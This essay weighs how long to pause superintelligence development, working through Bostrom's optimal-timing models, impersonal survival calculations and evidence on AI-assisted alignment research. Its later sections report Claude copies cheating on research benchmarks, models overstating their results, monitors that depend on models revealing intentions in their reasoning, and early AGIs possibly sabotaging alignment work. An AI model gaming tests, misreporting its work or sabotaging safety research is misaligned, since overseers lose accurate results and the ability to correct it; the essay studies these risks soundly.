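Some opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. The LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) writes in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause now would probably mean never developing superintelligence, and considers that outcome worse than a moderate existential risk.

The argument is mainly economic. On this account, AI advances because chips steadily improve (Moore's law) and because investors keep spending more. Investment drives most of the rapid progress, but it depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and investor confidence. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not come back, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

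Around September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* reported. That September, Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) named optimism about AI as the main cause of the past year's stock market gains. A sudden halt could cause a crash. But if investment is that fragile, an ordinary recession might end the boom too, and wolajacy's argument would then be a reason to expect stagnation with or without a pause.

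The fear has some historical support. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003. But both relied heavily on government money and had few paying customers. AI has a great many, and most proposals for delay would let companies keep serving them, which would keep money flowing into chips and data centres. AI funding also collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times.

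Even slow improvement in chips would probably be enough to restart progress. If the cost of compute halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $40 million in twenty years. If each halving took five years, it would cost $625 million. Many large companies could afford either amount without an investment boom. Chips might improve even more slowly if AI companies stopped buying so many, or if an agreement restricted their production. Lost momentum could therefore add years to a pause, but it seems unlikely to make the pause permanent.

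Law and public opinion are a more plausible cause of stagnation. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, partly because of high costs and the accident at Three Mile Island, but approvals did eventually resume. For most people alive today, a fifty-year stall would be nearly as bad as a permanent one, since they would miss the benefits either way. Someone who gives full weight to future generations would hardly mind a fifty-year stall but would care a great deal about a permanent one.

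For that second person, a pause is worthwhile if it reduces launch risk enough to outweigh the chance that it becomes permanent. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5%, for example, would raise the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 95%, provided that the pause ended. Even if never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, that pause would be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 16%. For a cut from 5% to 1%, the limit would be about 4%. Both limits are probably too low, because people could live good lives for a very long time without superintelligence.

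Supporters of delay could reduce the danger of prolonged stagnation by writing a halt that expired every ten years unless governments renewed it. Any government that wanted to extend the halt, whether for stagnation or safety, would then have to keep persuading others to renew it. But a single failed vote could restart the race before researchers were ready.

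## How long a delay the calculations support

Most people on both sides accept that people die while humanity waits and that research might make a later launch safer. How long to wait can then partly be calculated. The most detailed calculation is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people alive today. Similar calculations for the survival of humanity as a whole usually support a much longer wait.

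### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares the 40 years the average person has left with the 1,400 that a successful superintelligence might give them. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years if it is launched immediately and 40 if it is never launched. Launching gives them more expected years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

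Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the cure for ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, so that they could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would drop to 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good as life today.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, the relevant one for a long delay, launch risk falls while people wait. After t years the risk is P(t) = p·e^(−kt), where p is today's risk and k sets how fast it falls. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, k is about 0.105. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch.

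The best launch date is the one that gives people the most expected years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years they live afterwards if they survive the wait and the launch succeeds.

It is easier to see how this works by asking whether to wait one more year. Waiting reduces the risk by about k × P. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying first, but that only loses them the long life if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀ × (1 − P). They do get to live through the extra year, which is worth one part in 1,400 of the prize, or m₁. Waiting pays until the gain and the loss balance, which happens when launch risk has fallen to

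P = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about five percentage points. The harm from waiting that year is equivalent to only a little over one point, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. The benefit and harm of waiting longer balance when the risk reaches 18.6%, after 9.4 years. By then about a fifth of the people in the model have died. The average person still gains, because expected remaining life is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with the delayed one.

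Bostrom's tables list only the best wait, so they don't show how other delays compare with an immediate launch. On the same assumptions, a twenty-year delay would give people about 813 years, which is less than the 910 from the best wait but well above the 700 from an immediate launch. A delay would leave people worse off than an immediate launch only if it lasted more than about 28 years. So somebody who accepted every number in this example, and had to choose between ControlAI's twenty years and no delay, should choose the twenty years.

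### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The rate of safety progress affects the wait in an unexpected way. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 50% |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The calculations support the longest delays when research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. If research halves the risk every year, most of it is gone within a few years, and after that more people would die waiting for very small improvements. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%, which does not make up for a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch.

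From a starting risk of 50%, no constant rate of progress makes the best wait longer than ten years. To get a wait of twenty years out of this model, launch risk has to start at about 80% or higher, and progress at that starting point has to be about 2% or 3% a year. A risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year gives a wait of about 31 years. (The table that Bostrom posted has 14.3 years for this case, but a reader pointed out that this does not fit his own formula.)

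The basic model supports a long delay mainly for people who think that launching today would probably be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Many of the experts whom Scher and colleagues cite put the risk at around 10%. At that starting risk, launching at once is the best choice in the model, even if research removes a tenth of the risk every year.

### Caring less about the distant future

So far, the model gives a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year, but many people would give it less. When Bostrom adds a discount rate of 3% a year, the denominator of the formula becomes k + m₀ + 0.03, so people should wait until the risk is lower before they launch.

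Discounting gives people good reason to be more careful because it shrinks what they could gain relative to what they risk losing. At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what they risk, compared with 35 times without discounting.

Discounting is also where waits of many decades begin to appear.

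| Assumptions | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | No wait | 31 years |
| 1.5% discount rate | 10 years | 3 years | 67 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11 years | 29 years | 93 years |
| 5% discount rate | 13 years | 56 years | 120 years |
| 3%, and life after launch is twice as good | 7 years | No wait | 44 years |
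| 3%, and life after launch is ten times as good | 4 years | No wait | 17 years |

When progress is reasonably quick, these assumptions make little difference. When it is slow, the recommended wait ranges from none to half a century, depending on how impatient people are and how pleasant they expect the future to be. Bostrom also considers the case where each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before. With a 3% discount rate and life after the launch twice as good, this changes the result in the middle column from no wait to about four years, and raises the 44-year wait to about 46.

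The model counts only people who are alive now, and hardly any of them would still be alive after 93 years. A wait that long in this table therefore means that launching is a bad gamble for almost all of them. This is close to a recommendation never to launch. It gives no positive reason to launch in the 2110s, because the calculation leaves out the people who would benefit then.

### The death rate in the model is too high

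Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its life expectancy of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point. Even large changes to it move the best wait by only a few years in the example where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year. A life expectancy of a million years would shorten the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1, and one of 100 years would lengthen it to about 14.

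The death rate before the launch matters much more. Bostrom models 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the risk comes near the end of those years, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the model implies.

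Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% a year matches the actual death rate. Using it in Bostrom's formula raises the best wait in the same example from 9.4 years to about 20. This is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A rate of 1% gives about 17 years. Either correction roughly doubles the wait and brings it close to the threshold for a long delay, without counting future generations or assuming an extreme starting risk.

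The same formula gives very different results for different people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so in the model that person loses nothing by waiting for now, and any progress makes waiting worthwhile. A person with a 10% chance of dying each year, which is typical of people in their mid-eighties in rich countries, would want to launch once the risk fell to about 48%. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, that person would wait about four months. An average over the whole population represents neither person well.

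### Counting future generations

Bostrom had planned to do the calculation from an impersonal view as well, but dropped it to keep the paper from growing longer. Carlsmith considers leaving future people out of such a decision "a morally glaring omission". Binder's simple 2021 model, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, includes them by looking instead for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

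Let h be the background hazard, here the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys civilisation for good. Humanity survives a wait of t years with probability e^(−ht), and then survives the launch with probability 1 − P(t). Multiplying the two gives the chance of reaching a good future:

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t))

This is highest when launch risk has fallen to h/(h + k). The formula is nearly the same as Bostrom's, but it uses a hazard to civilisation in place of the death rate of individuals, which is far higher. The following waits come from putting Carlsmith's hazard of 0.1% a year into Binder's formula, and neither Binder nor Carlsmith published them.

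| Launch risk today | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 months | No wait |
| 10% | 22 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 170 years |
| 95% | 44 years | 234 years |

On these figures, someone who starts from the often-quoted 10% risk and thinks research would remove a tenth of it each year should want a long delay. Under Bostrom's basic model, the same person should want no delay. Differences in ethics can therefore account for most of the disagreement about how long to wait, even between people who agree on every fact.

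The table also supports Carlsmith's complaint that some advocates of restraint talk as though it would be worthwhile even if launch risk were 1% or less, without asking how fast waiting would reduce that risk. At a risk of 1%, even a calculation that counts only humanity's long-term survival supports a delay of at most seven months in these two cases.

Most of the gain comes in the early years, as it did for people alive today. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity's chance of a good outcome rises from 50% to 82% after ten years, 92% after twenty and 95% after thirty-eight. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the chance reaches 58% after twenty years, 74% after a century and 77% after 170 years. Even then, nearly a quarter of the possible futures end badly, some because the launch fails and others because something else goes wrong during the wait.

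Carlsmith's break-even test is whether another year would cut launch risk by more than the yearly losses from waiting. It doesn't identify a best date, so a government could apply it again each year without forecasting progress decades ahead. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% progress, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by five percentage points. By the twenty-second year the reduction is about half a point, which is less than the 0.75% annual risk of death to individuals. By the thirty-eighth it is about a tenth of a point, roughly equal to the annual hazard to civilisation.

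The background hazard is also a guess, and the best wait is sensitive to it. If other dangers add three percentage points of risk every decade, the highest figure in the debate about a thousand-year pause, the 38-year wait falls to 27 years and the 170-year wait to 76. If the only other danger were natural disasters, with a 0.1% chance per century of ending civilisation, the waits would be about 80 and 620 years. Carlsmith adds that the hazard could rise during the wait, for instance if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, and that a safe superintelligence might not end other dangers straight away. A rising hazard would shorten the best wait, while lingering dangers after launch would lengthen it, because launching would achieve less. If superintelligence removed only half of the background hazard, the 38-year wait would become about 44 years.

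Binder's formula also implies that safety research could lead a government to launch earlier than would be best for humanity. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of destruction by its rivals, and cared only about its own survival, would launch once the risk of launching fell below about 9%. Humanity as a whole would do better if the government waited until that risk fell to 0.9%. If researchers published a method that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government might therefore launch when it would otherwise have waited, at nearly nine times the risk that would be best for everyone.

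### Between the two views

Almost everyone cares about people not yet born, but less about a stranger in the year 5000 than about their own child. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people with such intermediate views would delay superintelligence if they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of all later generations.

With a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would launch after eight months and could expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they accepted a tenth less (about 1,008 years), they could wait eleven years, and the launch risk would be about 6% instead of nearly 19%. Across all the combinations in Bostrom's basic table, giving up a tenth added at least four years to the wait, and often ten to twenty. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case.

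This result weakens the case for haste more than any argument about which ethical view is correct. Near the best date, people lose relatively little by waiting longer, so even a mild concern for what comes after them changes the answer a great deal. The result uses Bostrom's high death rate, and with a lower one people would lose even less by waiting.

### Growth against extinction

In a 2024 paper that Bostrom also summarises, Charles Jones poses a related problem in terms of income. A planner must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly additional income loses its value as people get richer.

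Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, incomes would not grow without it, and each year of running it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Suppose also that people today value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. The planner should then keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, because at that point the 1% risk of extinction cancels out the 10% gain in income.

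If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the planner stops after forty years. By then incomes have risen about 55-fold, and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If additional income loses its value faster, so that doubling a person's income makes the next unit of spending worth a quarter as much instead of half, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. Nobody has measured people's attitudes to extreme wealth well enough to choose confidently between these assumptions.

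The planner will tolerate far more risk once AI also reduces death rates, because people who already have most of what they want to buy still want to stay alive. This supports Bostrom's decision to concentrate on lifespan, but it also shows how heavily his conclusions depend on that decision. Anyone who expects superintelligence to make people rich without making them live much longer should want a more cautious policy than his.

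A later economics paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), reaches a conclusion that depends less on such choices. It finds that society spends much too little on AI safety, even assuming that each doubling of income is worth the same. Spending more would reduce the need to wait if the money bought faster progress on safety.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

Bostrom notes in a footnote that launch risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch would kill. One reader pointed out that, in the launch-or-never model, this makes a 97% chance that everybody dies exactly as good as a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that deal monstrous, even though it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

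Bostrom replied that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, but that this does not establish what risk is acceptable. His later models include more of what people care about. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were identical, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

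The first reply is fair about the 97% figure, but the objection applies equally to a lower one. In the example with a 50% risk, the second model has the AI launched when the remaining risk is almost 19%, which the model would treat as equivalent to killing nearly one in five of the people still alive. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die also applies much better to a government that declines to regulate than to the company that launches the AI.

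The formula sets a level of risk at which to launch, and that level stays the same from year to year while research brings the actual risk closer to it. The same reader was therefore mistaken to worry that following the model would mean never launching, because a three-year wait calculated today might become another three-year wait when somebody runs the model again next year. Bostrom does describe a real risk of repeated delay. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group of leaders could find its own reasons to delay again.

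### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects more broadly that Bostrom's paper counts only existing people, and mainly the length and quality of their lives rather than what they want. He argues that most people would never accept a large chance of human extinction in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to. Haggstrom points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive.

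Bostrom has partly answered readers with similar complaints. He thinks the person-affecting view could be one component of a more complicated ethics, and that it helps to work out what each component implies separately. He also argues that the view is closer to how governments behave than its critics admit, because voters and politicians care much more about current citizens than about people in future millennia. Critics replied that governments plan many decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. That gives Bostrom some support, but a person can think extinction is no worse in kind than other disasters and still care a good deal about it.

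Haggstrom is angriest about the paper's disclaimer, which he calls a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions after readers had absorbed them. The criticism has some merit, since Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, then in the next sentence offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a practical upshot. But Bostrom also gives more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, and a reader who dislikes his conclusion still has to answer those.

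Haggstrom considers consent the most important omission from these calculations. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No calculation of life expectancy can replace that agreement, just as good odds don't entitle a surgeon to operate without the patient's consent. But a long delay also imposes a risk on the old and the sick, who might refuse it. A vote could settle the matter between them and everyone else, but people on the losing side could still die as a result.

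Other readers pointed out that the model omits some outcomes. In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. A superintelligence that obeyed a cruel or indifferent elite could produce something worse than either for most people, and this possibility would make an early launch less attractive. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, which would make an early launch more attractive.

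### How much the inputs can bear

All these results depend on a launch risk and a rate of safety progress that nobody has measured. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is unusually open about where such numbers come from. It starts with Ord's estimate of a 10% risk this century, which already assumes serious efforts at safety. It supposes that the risk might be 90% or more with no safety work, and chooses 50% as a value in between. It then guesses that each year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so alignment would take about fifty years to solve.

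According to the essay, such estimates need only be right to within a factor of ten, because most other existential risks are far smaller. That is reasonable for deciding whether some delay would help humanity survive, but much less so for deciding how long the delay should be. If the risk from AI started at 50% and fell steadily by one percentage point a year, Binder's model with Carlsmith's hazard would justify waiting the full fifty years, while Bostrom's basic model would justify no wait at all. In the impersonal calculation, a tenfold reduction in the rate of progress, from 10% a year to 1%, lengthens the justified delay from 38 years to 170.

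The models also assume that the world after a wait is the same as the world before it, except that launching has become safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this assumption for a single AI laboratory that pauses and then resumes the exact path it would otherwise have taken. The assumption fails because available compute grows during the pause, which lets the laboratory move faster when it resumes. If that extra speed made the launch more dangerous, part of the safety gained during the wait would be lost. A halt that also limited chip production would reduce this problem.

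Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The general pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure, and it holds in both kinds of model. Waiting decades is hard to justify when launch risk is low. If the risk is high and research steadily reduces it, waiting at least a few years is worthwhile even for people who care only about those now alive, and concern for later generations can extend the wait to decades or more.

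When the rate of progress is uncertain, the chance of a good outcome is higher if people can adjust the launch date as they learn than if they must fix it in advance. Suppose that launch risk is 50% today and is equally likely to fall by 10% a year or by 1%. In Binder's model, the best fixed date is about a century from now, which gives an 82% chance of a good outcome. If people could instead see how quickly the risk was falling, they could launch after 38 years in the fast case or 170 in the slow one, and the chance would be about 86%.

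## Whether safety would improve during the wait

Waiting makes superintelligence safer only if people learn something useful in the meantime, and there is disagreement about what that takes. Thirty years of work on theory and on today's models could achieve a great deal if safety research mainly needs time. But if it mainly needs access to the advanced systems themselves, researchers might spend most of those years studying the wrong thing.

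### Bostrom's burst of progress

Bostrom's basic model assumes that launch risk falls at a constant rate, but another model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets the rate change once AGI exists. Before then, safety research makes moderate progress, because researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know how AGI will work. Afterwards, they can experiment on AGI itself under safeguards and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress once researchers have used up the easiest ideas.

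In one version, research cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. From then on it manages only 2% a year. These pauses, counted from the arrival of AGI, would be best for people alive today:

| When AGI arrives | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
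|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years, with risk falling 5% a year until then | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| In 20 years, with risk falling 5% a year until then | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these results are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes the rate of progress drops. The recommended waits therefore mostly reflect his guess about how long the burst of safety progress lasts. Over 1.3 years, the burst removes only about 48% of the risk, so a risk of 50% would still be about 26% at launch.

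On these assumptions, a twenty-year halt before AGI looks like a poor use of time. If the risk starts at 50% and people alive today could choose how fast to reach AGI, they would do best to reach it immediately and launch 1.3 years later. Even at a starting risk of 95%, they would want to launch after about ten years in total.

The answer is very different for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival. With AGI available now and Carlsmith's background hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's formula gives a best pause of about six years for an initial risk of 10%, 33 years for 20%, and 78 years for 50%. These figures have not been published; they come from combining Bostrom's rates with the formula. A long delay could therefore still make sense, but the burst suggests waiting after AGI exists instead of before. As MIRI warns, that kind of pause would be harder to enforce.

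Bostrom also asks how safety tests would change the wait and the risk if nobody knew how dangerous the first AGI was. If AGI is available now, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress after the burst is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results persuade people to launch sooner. These effects are modest partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

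The burst is an assumption, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. Some of the best evidence for it comes from an experiment at Anthropic, which gave its model Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 ways to correct the early model's behaviour. Within 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap between that model's safety scores and perfect ones, nearly as much as the 72% Anthropic closed in the released version.

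That is remarkably fast, and it was possible only because Sonnet had the actual model to work on. But Anthropic already had tests for these faults and published research on how to reduce them. After AGI arrived, researchers would also have to find new dangers. The experiment makes a burst of progress on known faults more believable, but it doesn't measure how much of the total risk comes from those faults.

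### What people could learn without stronger models

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that experience with today's models will carry over to superintelligence. He told Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he expects a "phase shift" once systems become more capable than the people supervising them, and all existing evidence comes from before that shift.

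Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. They then taught it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when it answered questions, but this behaviour did not carry over to poetry, and it would readily write racist poems.

The story also gives some support to Bostrom, because the developers discovered the problem by having the model write poems and could then change the training and try again. Irving, like Yudkowsky and Soares, worries that people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. If so, they need to know beforehand how its behaviour will change.

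He therefore wants much more theory. His new nonprofit, Resolution, plans to combine mathematics with small experiments that imitate the problems of supervising something more capable than oneself. Resolution can be useful without producing a complete proof of safety. Showing that one approach to alignment faces a fundamental obstacle would give companies a reason to abandon that approach and might persuade governments to slow down.

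Irving thinks researchers have neglected theory because AI companies kept succeeding by tinkering. He also expects AI to be unusually good at theory, since models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. The groundbreaking mathematics that OpenAI's chief scientist reported in November makes this more plausible. If Irving is right, a halt that left today's models running could bring rapid progress in theory. Somebody would then have to show that the theory applied to a real system with billions of weights, which could take much longer than proving the theorems.

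Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, does not need stronger models either. Scher and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes find and activate particular features inside a model, but that nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Researchers therefore still have plenty to study in existing models. A superintelligence might work quite differently inside, but researchers who could not explain a model from 2026 would have little hope of explaining a far more advanced one.

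Time would also allow some improvements that require no new discoveries. Irving points out that during a pause, developers could use safer methods that make a model two to ten times slower, which are hard for any company to choose during a race. Governments could train inspectors and decide in advance who may approve a launch. Carlsmith adds that people could use the time to get better at weighing evidence and making decisions together. These are good uses of a few years, but most would not obviously take several decades.

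Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years and wants AI development to slow down now. He thinks the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but he objects that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Could early AGIs do the research?

Bostrom's burst depends partly on AGI helping to align its successors. OpenAI once had a team with this aim, and Anthropic still treats it as a priority. Scher and colleagues concede that this approach might work if companies became far more cautious, but they have two objections.

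One objection to relying on early AGIs to align a superintelligence is that they may not be capable enough. The task looks very difficult, and a system that could do it quickly might also be able to take over. The other objection is that people may not be able to trust or control early AGIs. The systems would have to either want to help or do useful work under safeguards even if they didn't want to. Scher and colleagues think each possibility looks unlikely, and that it would be hard to be confident of either.

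Much depends on whether there is a level at which AI is useful for alignment research but not yet dangerous. A system too weak to solve the whole problem could still run experiments, find mistakes and compare methods, and it would be less able to sabotage the work unnoticed. The danger is greater if only a very capable system can make the important discoveries, because people would have to trust conclusions they could not check.

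Carlsmith is more hopeful, and considers automated alignment research essential because human researchers are scarce and slow. But automated research would take time too. Even if a thousand AI systems produced a thousand proposals in a day, people would still have to wait for training runs to finish, look for sabotage and decide which results to believe. If a rival was going to launch in three months, much of that checking would never happen.

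This is a good reply to the claim that automation makes delay unnecessary, but reliable automated researchers could still cut the necessary wait from decades to a few years.

### Tests of AI as an alignment researcher

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model had to teach a stronger one. The stronger model scored 0% if it was no better than its teacher afterward, and 100% if it did as well as it could have if trained on correct answers.

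Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier research and reached 23%. The copies of Claude reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method, developed on a different kind of task, also scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. The copies did better when each began with a different hint about where to look. Without the hints, they soon settled on similar ideas.

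However, the experiment used small models, and its success did not carry over to a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training systems. The model improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but also note that Claude's ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data it works with.

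Claude also cheated. On mathematics problems, one copy found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the stronger model choose that answer every time. On coding problems, it found that it could run the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these tricks. Wen and colleagues found that limiting Claude's submissions prevented cheating only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

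In a later study, Anthropic had Claude try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and its methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average.

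The comparison gave Claude an advantage. In one run, Claude made more than 150 attempts, whereas the humans had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. Even so, Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude also mostly refined existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used a single published technique. Still, much of ordinary safety research consists of refining known techniques, and Claude can apparently do this cheaply and well.

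These results weaken the objection that early AGIs would not be capable enough to help, since models short of AGI are already helping. The results on trust are less reassuring. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of Claude's work, or 2.4%. But the monitor was a version of Claude, and it relied on Claude revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

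Anthropic chose the weak-teacher problem because, unlike most alignment problems, it has a single, objective score. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from coming up with ideas to designing tests that AI systems doing research can't pass by exploiting loopholes.

### Inventing methods, and keeping up with the race

AI has done worse when it had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to find a new training technique that worked as well as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups made the results sound better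 than they were. Two newer models, which already knew about the technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests cover only three research problems, and companies have released stronger models since. AI's recent success in mathematics shows that it can produce important new ideas. But a mathematician can check a proof, whereas a proposal for aligning superintelligence might look convincing for years and still be wrong. The habit of overstating results, which Epoch AI observed, would be especially harmful in alignment research.

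AI is speeding up AI development, which safety researchers have to keep up with. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself, from a fairly vague prompt. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

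The estimated acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the acceleration is real and compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

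Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for safety research. If companies start improving AI twice as fast while safety research continues at its old pace, researchers will have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. A halt would immediately give them more time to study existing models, even if it didn't speed up their research. This strengthens the case for a halt of any length, including three years.

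None of these experiments measures the rate of safety progress needed to calculate an ideal delay. When Claude closes 65% of a gap in test scores, launch risk does not necessarily fall by 65%, and it might not fall at all if the tests miss the real danger.

### Making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the halt to make people more intelligent, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes as creating a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses".

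Embryo selection is the most developed method. Companies already score the genomes of embryos from fertility treatment, and parents can choose among them. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal *Cell* that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic predictors would increase the gain. If a whole generation gained 2.5 points, the number of people with an IQ above 160 would roughly double. That might be valuable, but Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who are smarter than any existing genius.

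Gene editing could in principle achieve much more, because it would not limit parents to the variants they already carry. Doctors can treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's blood cells, but that requires changing only one site in the genome. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and scientists often cannot tell whether a variant matters or merely sits close to one that does. Editing embryos is also much riskier than editing blood cells. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and a court later sent him to prison.

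The children would then have to grow up. If scientists needed ten years to make the editing work, the children began alignment research at 25, and they solved the problem ten years later, the halt would last about 45 years. A second round of enhancement, if needed, would add roughly another 25. AI could speed up the early biology, but as Carlsmith notes, the enhanced researchers would still think at the speed of human brains, and there would be few of them.

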